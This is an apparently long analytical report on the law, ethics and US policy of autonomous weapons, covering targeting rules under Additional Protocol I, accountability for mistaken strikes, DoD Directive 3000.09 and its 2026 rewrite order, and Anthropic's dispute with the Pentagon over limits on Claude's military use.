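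The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies that such arguments compare machines with an idealised human. A fair comparison must count the soldiers who showed mercy and also those who felt none and deliberately killed civilians. A soldier who can depart from the rules can spare a man he could lawfully shoot, but he can also shoot a prisoner. If a machine prevented a hundred murders for every act of mercy it ruled out, few people under fire would prefer to face the soldier.

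The dignity argument also seems to rule out too much. A man killed by an artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away had no chance to appeal to anyone either. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise this difficulty, and ask what separates a soldier who fires at coordinates from headquarters from the people who program and launch an autonomous weapon. They answer that the soldier can still refuse to fire. But he can't see the target, so he is unlikely to refuse out of pity.

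Heller's criticism works well against the claim that human soldiers are kinder on balance. It is less effective against the claim that some human choice should remain, because a drone could need a person's consent before it attacks and also refuse unlawful orders. Such a drone would stop many of the murders and leave room for mercy, though like any weapon that needs consent, it wouldn't suit every use.

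### Could designers program restraint?

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon might one day imitate human restraint, which would weaken their argument. Designers could probably program some of this restraint, such as a rule against attacking a person who is unarmed, wounded or running away, even if he is a lawful target. Such a rule could save more lives than occasional human pity because the weapon would apply it every time. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to do this, and they suggest that programmed mercy would still be part of a script.

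A weapon could also spare people at random, for example by letting one lawful target in twenty go. That would meet the objection if all that mattered was that nobody knew the outcome in advance and everyone targeted could hope. But the weapon would be as likely to spare a sniper as the man with the trousers, and hardly anyone would call that mercy. People value Orwell's restraint because he saw something about the man and responded to it. Programmed restraint captures part of that when its rules specify good reasons to hold fire, but it can't respond to a reason that nobody thought to include.

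### What the public thinks

In a January 2026 survey, 1,000 people in each of nine countries (the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland) said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that the least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People were more willing to accept AI that suggested targets or attacks, and more willing still to accept uses that did not involve killing.

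Even so, the average answer for the autonomous system fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect people who reject lethal autonomy on principle to object more strongly to an offensive one.

The survey also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected on principle were less willing to accept the autonomous system, but hardly differed from others in their support for military AI overall. Beliefs about how useful AI is for society predicted support much better, even for the autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think a powerful technology is too dangerous to leave to the other side.

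## What does the law of war require of the person who lets a weapon choose its targets?

The law of war requires anyone who launches an autonomous weapon to judge beforehand whether the attacks it may make will be lawful. No treaty requires a person to approve each target. But an officer who sends a drone over a valley for two hours has to consider every vehicle it might hit in that time, including ones that have not arrived yet.

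Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, note in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of these rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

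The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A hotel can meet this test while troops are staying there and stop meeting it when they leave. Distinction also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those that nobody has directed at a specific military objective and those made with a weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit.

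Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Whether a commander complied depends on what they could expect at the time, not on how the attack turned out. Expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, so an officer who attacks a tank parked against an electricity substation has to consider the effect on the hospital that the substation supplies.

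Article 57 of the Protocol adds further precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and give a warning where circumstances allow. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

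The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can contact. If refugees enter the valley after the drone has lost its link, the officer may argue that cancelling the attack wasn't feasible, just as an artillery crew can't recall a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while the drone may keep searching for hours. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the unit also has fibre-optic drones that could carry out the attack with a pilot watching, jamming is a poor reason to send one that nobody can recall.

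### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A weapon detects 95 per cent of the tanks in its area and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. It attacks everything it takes for a tank and has enough munitions to do so. If there are T tanks and C civilian vehicles, it will on average hit 0.95 × T tanks and 0.02 × C civilian vehicles. The civilian share of its hits is therefore about:

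0.02C ÷ (0.95T + 0.02C)

With 10 tanks in the area, the results depend heavily on the traffic:

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Tanks hit, on average | Civilian vehicles hit, on average | Civilian share of hits | Chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 9.5 | 4 | 30% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 20 | 68% | Almost 100% |

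The weapon is the same in every row of the table. As with Patriot in 2003, the officer can learn little from a low error rate until she also knows how many civilian vehicles the weapon will encounter.

That number depends largely on limits she sets. Suppose the tanks are parked and 100 civilian vehicles an hour use the valley road. The weapon detects 200 of them in two hours, but only 20 in 12 minutes. If it can find the tanks in 12 minutes, searching for the rest of the two hours adds civilian deaths and no military benefit. She could also wait until night, when perhaps 10 vehicles an hour use the road, or draw the search area to exclude the road. Engineers would have to reduce the software's error rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent to get the same improvement, and they can't do that on the morning of an attack.

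The arithmetic assumes that the weapon assesses each vehicle once and that its errors are independent. If it assessed each of 20 parked cars ten times, with a separate 2 per cent risk of error each time, it would attack three or four of them on average instead of 0.4. Errors may also come in clusters. If the software mistakes one kind of farm machine for a tank, the weapon may make no errors for weeks and then attack a whole row of these machines at harvest time. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles the weapon might wrongly attack in a single day.

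### How many mistakes make the attack unlawful?

The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. On that reading, the attack in an area with 200 civilian vehicles is clearly unlawful, because the officer has a 98 per cent chance of hitting at least one. With 20 vehicles the chance is one in three, and it is less clear whether that counts as a reasonable expectation.

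*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends a less demanding view, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand distinction, which forbids directing attacks at civilians or attacking indiscriminately. If so, an occasional error doesn't make an attack on tanks unlawful. This is right about human soldiers, since the law doesn't treat every reasonable mistake as a crime. But a soldier who mistakes a van for a tank didn't know beforehand that he would, while the officer in the example can calculate before launch that about four civilian vehicles will be hit. That makes it difficult to describe the hits as accidents.

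She might instead treat the four vehicles as incidental harm and ask whether it is excessive. The answer depends on what counts as one attack. If each strike is a separate attack, a strike on a civilian van brings no military advantage, so any death it causes is excessive. If the whole two hours is one attack, she can weigh the harm to the people in four vehicles against the destruction of nine or ten tanks, and a commander facing an armoured assault might consider that harm acceptable.

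Several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, assess military advantage for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several loitering munitions sent against the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise it would assess each strike separately. The ten tanks might count as one objective if they form a company preparing to advance, but hardly if they are stragglers from different units. The ICRC also holds that every attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment when a human can make the legal judgment.

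### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a legal review long before an officer uses the weapon. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess what the weapon does when soldiers use it as expected.

In the example, reviewers could measure the 95 and 2 per cent in tests, provided that the test vehicles, weather and camouflage resembled the real ones. They couldn't know how much traffic would be in the valley, so a useful approval would come with conditions, such as a maximum search time near a public road, and the officer would have to check that her mission met them.

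Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares anti-personnel landmines with the Phalanx gun to show why the setting matters. Neither can tell a civilian from a soldier. Many states have banned the mines, but Phalanx causes little concern because it works where civilians are rarely at risk. Corn thinks states should field more advanced autonomous weapons only after validating that they will comply with the law about as reliably as a human soldier, or better. He adds that soldiers are autonomous too, since no training guarantees what they will do.

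Corn's standard is sensible, but a software update can change every drone in an army at once, which doesn't happen with soldiers. The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning or another modification changes how it selects targets. An army that retrains its drones' recognition software every month to identify the enemy's latest camouflage would need monthly reviews. These would probably require automated tests on a fixed set of difficult cases, with a lawyer deciding beforehand which failures block the update. Such tests could reveal, for example, that an update that improved the detection of tanks had doubled the error rate for buses.

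### Two readings of the law's silence

States wrote these rules before they had to consider machines that search for targets over land, so the lack of any rule on approving individual targets can be read in two ways.

Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law is enough. Replying to campaigners for a complete ban, they call such a ban unsupportable in law, policy and "operational good sense". In their view, the law would already prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons outright and severely limit the use of others. For the rest, only particular uses would be unlawful. On this reading, the commander who decides to use a weapon in a particular place remains responsible, whether or not she chose each target herself.

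They also argued that an autonomous weapon might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, and warned that enemies would jam weapons that depend on an operator, as has happened in Ukraine. They considered a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage, but that argument is weaker now.

Miller, then a military lawyer in the US Army, supports a similar reading in *Command Responsibility* (2021). He observes that commanders control operations through rules of engagement, boundaries, time limits and lists of protected places, and that the law holds them to this kind of control. They have never controlled every pull of a trigger. He would define meaningful human control in the same terms. A commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do and explain it to her forces, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate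 if it does something unexpected.

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC argues that these are people, and that they can't delegate to a machine the judgment of whether an attack is lawful. A machine may measure a vehicle's shape and heat, but a person has to decide whether hitting whatever fits that description will be lawful at a given place and time. In 2019 the CCW's group of government experts also affirmed that human judgment is essential for using these weapons lawfully.

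The two readings are fairly close. The ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons are lawful under strict limits, so it does not claim that existing law requires approval for each target. Nor do Schmitt and Thurnher say that a commander may launch a weapon without considering what it might hit. They have the stronger argument on whether each target needs individual approval, because such a rule would make much of today's missile defence unlawful, and states have never treated those systems as unlawful. The ICRC is more convincing about what the commander has to know. If she can't estimate what will trigger the weapon, she has no basis for any of the judgments required under article 57.

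### The rules that the ICRC wants

The ICRC thinks that existing law leaves too much to interpretation, and since 2021 it has called for a new treaty. Its proposals would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict all others in several ways:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.
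- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Users would have to limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off in time. If that wasn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

These restrictions would allow only the first row of the worked example, where the valley has no civilian vehicles. That would remove most of the difficult legal judgments, but it would also be a considerable military disadvantage. Armies move much of their fuel and ammunition in ordinary trucks, which are not military by nature, so a drone could not search for them without a person's approval. The ICRC wants this limit because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks.

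The ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to apply. The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after launch, and about swarms whose members interact in ways nobody planned. But most recognition software stays fixed during a mission. Its makers can't fully explain why it mistakes one van for a tank, though they can measure how often it makes such mistakes. The weapon in the example may pass if knowing its error rate is enough, but few weapons that use neural networks would pass if the user had to be able to explain each mistake. A workable rule would need to specify what tests a weapon has to pass and in what conditions.

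The case for the ban on targeting people rests largely on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands is surrendering, but to a sensor he may look much like one who is lifting a weapon to his shoulder. States disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France take as surrender and Canada and the United States take as a wish to talk. A wounded man may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave his arms in pain. The ICRC adds that if a swarm keeps attacking people who are already out of the fight, this could amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives.

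In an August 2026 paper to the CCW's expert group, the ICRC objected that the group's draft omitted both the ban on targeting people and the limit to objects that are military by nature. It proposed forbidding any lethal autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or has a target profile that represents people. Much of this wording repeats the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also warned that police forces, criminals and terrorists might acquire such weapons.

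The ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference in November failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 3 December, in a post on its law and policy blog titled *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC called on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

A supporter of existing law could object that the ban would forbid some lawful and useful weapons, such as a gun that guards a minefield no civilian could enter. But the ban would cover only guns that fire by themselves, so such a gun could detect an intruder and alert a soldier, who would decide whether to fire. The soldier would usually have time to decide, because people on foot move much more slowly than missiles. The ban would still allow attacks on tanks with crews inside, because the tank, rather than its crew, triggers the weapon. That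 is a weakness if the objection is to machines killing people at all, but the distinction makes sense if the concern is mistaken identity, because few civilians drive tanks and the weapon wouldn't have to recognize raised hands as surrender.

The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies come to depend on a weapon. States outlawed blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle, and have kept to the ban much better than to the one on mines. States may already be losing the chance to ban autonomous weapons that target people this early, if the reports from Ukraine are right.

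### Who answers for a death that nobody intended?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered who that could be when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, or a commander who didn't control its choice, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. He concluded that using the weapon is wrong if none of them can be held responsible. Later writers call this problem the responsibility gap.

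Suppose the weapon in the valley mistakes a baker's van for a tank and kills the baker. The officer wanted to destroy tanks and did not know the baker existed. The law might hold someone accountable in several ways.

**Criminal intent.** Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She does not have to know who the victim will be. A man who throws a grenade into a crowd can't defend himself by saying that he chose nobody in particular. This weakens Castellanos-Jankiewicz's point that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia attack chose a category of target rather than a victim.

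The result therefore depends on what the officer knew. If she knew about the error rate and the 200 vehicles, she was almost certain that the weapon would hit at least one civilian vehicle. A prosecutor would still have to prove a particular crime by showing either that she directed the attack at civilians or that she knew the harm would be clearly excessive. She would reply that she was attacking ten tanks. If she expected only 20 vehicles, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle was only one in three, and the prosecutor would almost certainly fail to prove intent under article 30.

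Some courts accept less than this. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, writes that war crimes require a "willful" act, which lawyers usually take to include recklessness as well as intent. That could cover an officer who knew the road was busy and launched anyway, but not one who checked the traffic, chose a quiet hour and was unlucky. Crootof thinks nobody should face criminal punishment in such a case, and it is hard to disagree, since the officer did everything the law required.

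Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fully close the accountability gap, even though "should have known" is a lower standard than intent, because a subordinate has to commit a crime first and a drone can't commit one. A colonel might be liable for letting a lieutenant launch the weapon recklessly, but not if the lieutenant acted reasonably.

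Miller replies that commanders can still be held accountable when a weapon does something unforeseen, because they have duties to train their forces, investigate possible violations and correct them. This does little for the baker but much more for people the weapon might hit later. Once an inquiry finds that the software mistakes vans for tanks, any officer who uses it on the same road knows about the danger. The inquiry needs evidence, so an army that wanted to meet Miller's conditions would have the drone transmit a record of what its sensors detected before it struck.

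A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, even if nobody proves that a particular soldier meant to commit one. If launching the weapon was an indiscriminate attack, the state owes reparation, but generally to another state, so the baker's family would depend on their government to pursue the claim. If the officer took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable judgment, there may have been no violation, in which case the family is owed nothing. States sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

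**War torts.** Crootof's solution borrows from tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people pay for harm they cause without necessarily treating them as criminals. Tort law grew in the nineteenth century, when factories and railways accidentally injured large numbers of people. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are similar, because they are too useful for states to give up and so unpredictable that serious accidents are inevitable. She would make states strictly liable, without proof of fault, for serious violations of the law of war that these weapons cause, even if no individual acted wilfully.

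The baker's family would have a much better claim under this scheme, though they might still have to show that his death amounted to a serious violation. A later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), addresses that problem more broadly. It points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, however many people it affects and whatever the weapon.

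Liability would also give the state a reason to limit how its officers use the weapon. If the state had to pay for every civilian vehicle the weapon hit, the two-hour search by day would cost it ten times as much on average as the 12-minute one. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. Crootof also acknowledges that governments have shown little interest in creating this kind of international liability.

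Compensation doesn't do everything that a trial does. Human Rights Watch (2015), a campaigning organisation, argues that personal accountability deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty condemned. It thinks neither criminal nor civil law guarantees such accountability for fully autonomous weapons. But where nobody is guilty, a conviction would only punish a scapegoat. The victim's family would probably gain more from compensation and a public account of what went wrong.

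Sparrow's responsibility gap is therefore real, but its size depends on how predictable the weapon is. He had in mind machines whose choices nobody could predict. An officer who launches a weapon with a known 2 per cent error rate is taking a risk she can calculate, and a court can judge her for taking it. If nobody can predict what the weapon will do, she is less responsible for each particular death but more responsible for the decision to launch.

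The error rate may be wrong. If the manufacturer told the army that the weapon mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks and the true figure was 10 per cent, the officer would have expected 4 wrongful hits among 200 civilian vehicles and caused about 20. She relied on the number in good faith, and perhaps the lawyers who reviewed the weapon did too. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the expert group's 2026 text gives no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, and he wants a treaty to make them liable.

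## What does the United States allow, and can an AI company add limits of its own?

The United States allows its armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons, including ones that kill people. Senior officials must approve some kinds twice, other kinds are exempt, and no rule requires a person to approve each target. An AI company can refuse to supply software for these weapons. After Anthropic refused in 2026, the government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and two courts reached different conclusions about whether the government could do that.

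The main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, replaced it in January 2023. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.

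### How much human judgment is "appropriate"?

Under the directive, the people who command or operate an autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" in the directive or set a minimum. An officer who chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target for a drone, such as tanks, may have exercised enough judgment even if the drone finds the individual tanks.

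Even officers who work with the policy have misread it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone weapons, said that a human had to authorise an engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

The United States defended the flexible wording in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't control it by hand. Missile defence supports this, since a sailor can't study each missile that is five seconds away. A drone over a public road needs more human judgment, so a single rule would be too strict for missile defence or too loose for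 the drone.

But a flexible standard also lets the department decide for itself whether it has complied. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want the department to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit exceptions. They also want national laws and a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. They point out that the directive doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in American drone strikes.

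The department could answer part of this criticism, without adopting one level for everything, by publishing a minimum for each kind of weapon. For example, it could specify how long a drone may search near civilian traffic before a person must look again. Outsiders could then check a weapon against a standard set before anyone wanted to buy it.

The directive is more specific about when a weapon must stop. If it can't keep to its commander's limits on time and area, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone allowed to search a valley for two hours must do one or the other when the time is up, even if it has just found a tank. This rule protects people only as well as the commander's limits do, because a drone allowed to search for two days would rarely have to stop.

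### How much testing is enough?

The department must also test its weapons under realistic conditions, including attempts by an enemy to deceive them. The 2012 version of the directive said these measures would "ensure" that the weapons worked as expected, but the 2023 version claims only "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more accurate, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave everywhere. The directive doesn't put a number on this confidence.

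Such tests can require many trials. If a weapon makes mistakes independently at a rate *p*, its chance of completing *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Testers need about 300 trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon, because tests in a clear desert reveal little about how it will perform in a foggy town.

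The department accepts that some risk will remain. Under its definition of "failure", minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, but the directive leaves officials to decide what level is acceptable.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's research chief joins them for the first, and its acquisition chief for the second.

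At the first review, the officials must verify that the design allows human judgment, stays within the commander's limits, accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and comes with a plan for realistic tests. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. At the second, the officials check whether tests and training have shown that soldiers can use the weapon properly, whether its displays are clear, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly when it doesn't work as intended. They also need a finished legal review and a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures later.

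The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews, though not from testing or ordinary legal checks. Here is how the rules would probably apply to some examples:

| Weapon | Senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that steers itself to a tank its pilot marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| An automatic gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | It is an operator-supervised defence against objects |
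| The same gun on an uncrewed ship | No | The 2023 version also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| A device that automatically jams enemy radars | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A drone that searches a valley for any tank of one model | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defending anything nearby |
| A sentry gun that fires on people by itself | Yes | The exemption for defensive weapons covers only equipment as targets |

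The sentry gun's maker could therefore ask for approval. The directive does not ban weapons that select people as targets, a major difference from the treaty the ICRC wants.

An exempt weapon can still hit the wrong target. A battery like the Patriots that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 would probably be exempt, because it defends a base under an operator's supervision and fires at missiles and aircraft.

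Approval covers the use that officials reviewed. If the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially, it may need both reviews again. Commanders also can't use an exempt weapon in a way that would have required approval. Without this rule, the military could buy a missile as semi-autonomous and then fire it into a wide area to find its own target.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver may last. Under the 2012 version, a waiver couldn't remove the requirement for a legal review, but the 2023 version has no such exception. The change probably matters less than it seems, because the directive separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver would remove the senior officials' duty to check that those reviews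 were complete.

A provision by the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the secretary of defense to notify lawmakers of waivers. This can help them see if exceptions become routine. But the provision doesn't set the limit on the number of waivers that Human Rights Watch wanted, or necessarily require that the public be told about them.

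### The missing rule on lost links

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for lost or degraded communications, which have since become common in Ukraine. If the link failed, the weapon could attack only a target that an authorised person had already selected. For example, a drone could finish its attack on an already selected tank, but it could not choose another target.

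The 2023 version of the directive leaves out the communications rule. Paul Scharre, who headed the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also led the team behind an annotated comparison of the two versions (CNAS, 2023). The comparison calls another change to the treatment of uncrewed platforms slight, but the loss of the communications rule could matter more.

The definitions preserve much of the old rule's effect. If engineers intend a drone to hunt for a new tank after losing its communications link, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs the senior reviews. The old rule was not an absolute ban either, because senior officials could approve weapons that didn't follow it.

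The old rule made designers guarantee what the weapon would not do after losing its link, while the new exemption depends on what they intend it to do. Suppose a drone's tracking software drifts to another vehicle after jamming begins. The designers never intended this, so the drone still counts as semi-autonomous. Tests required by the general rules might catch the fault, but the old rule specified exactly what to look for. Restoring it would have little downside, since officials could still approve a drone meant to search without a link.

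### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He gave the order in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about using AI faster in national security. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also to make sure that AI is reliable and controllable. He kept commanders responsible for its use. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this leaves accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

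The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to its rules. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect soldiers and allies if it put weapons into service sooner, compressed their testing, or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The department could put weapons into service sooner without making the other two changes, for example by removing duplicated paperwork, but a 90-day deadline gave it little time to find out which steps were duplicates.

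Experts also disagreed about how much of the directive needed rewriting. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated but not completely replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change. It would treat software as a weapon system in its own right if the software combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when a separate drone carries the explosive.

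The current directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a program that ranks targets can fall outside its testing rules. The failures before the Minab strike happened largely in databases and analysis, long before a weapon reached the school, which is a good reason to test the whole process. However, counting the program as a weapon wouldn't automatically require senior officials to review it. If a person still selected each target, the program would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from their reviews. It would be more useful to test targeting software and its data together, whatever the department calls them.

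### What Congress might add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year that would write the directive's review process into law. The draft also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous and AI technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require weapons to have:

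- supervision by human operators and enough data for them to monitor the weapon;
- a way to intervene or end an attack, with a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The committee also wanted a central record of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

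*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says the amendment would effectively override Trump's order by keeping humans in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. Whether it would do so depends on what being in the chain means. The requirements the Arms Control Association lists would let people veto an attack but would not require their consent for each one, so a ship's gun could still fire by itself while a sailor watched.

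The draft would be stricter than the directive in one respect. The directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch, while the draft would require supervision and a way to intervene. That would be hard to reconcile with a drone that searches a valley without a communications link. Lawmakers would have to say whether a built-in time limit and self-destruct device count as a way to end an attack. If those don't count, the draft could rule out many of the drones that benefit most from autonomy because their links may be jammed.

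The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers, the office would struggle to run thousands of trials for more weapons.

None of this binds the Pentagon until the Senate and House agree on a final bill and it becomes law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

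### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising to field more drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September. It is meant to bring together drone work now scattered across the armed forces, and Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a military service.

A one-page memorandum of 30 November set the timetable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

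The reported plan covers organisation, purchases and training, and does not change who may select a target. But a command meant to build drones quickly and cheaply will probably send more designs to the same reviewers. It could help them by collecting failure reports from every service in one place. It could also spread a software fault to every service at once, so its commander would need the power to ground a whole type of drone as well as to buy it.

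### Anthropic's two exceptions

The directive sets out what soldiers and officials may do. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over whether a supplier could add its own limits through its contract. The company was already supplying its AI model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, including on classified networks.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive named two uses that the company would not support: mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but thought fully autonomous weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense".

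He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power the weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He said the weapons also lacked the judgment of trained troops and needed safeguards that did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

This is a claim about engineering, so evidence could change it. But neither Amodei nor the directive gives an acceptable error rate. A weapon's purpose matters too, because software too unreliable to find soldiers in a town might be reliable enough to spot a missile over the sea. Amodei's exception would have been easier to apply if it had listed specific tasks and tests for each.

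It also left open the question of wording that Horowitz and Kahn raised. Amodei meant weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", while the directive's term also covers weapons that an operator can stop. The two sides could therefore have disagreed about whether the exception covered a gun that an operator can stop, though they also disagreed about more than wording.

The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force the company to drop its limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. They are less contradictory than he suggests, because depending on a supplier's product can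 itself give a government reason to worry about that supplier.

Accounts differ about what started the quarrel. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the company had questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. Both could be true if Anthropic asked about the operations without opposing them.

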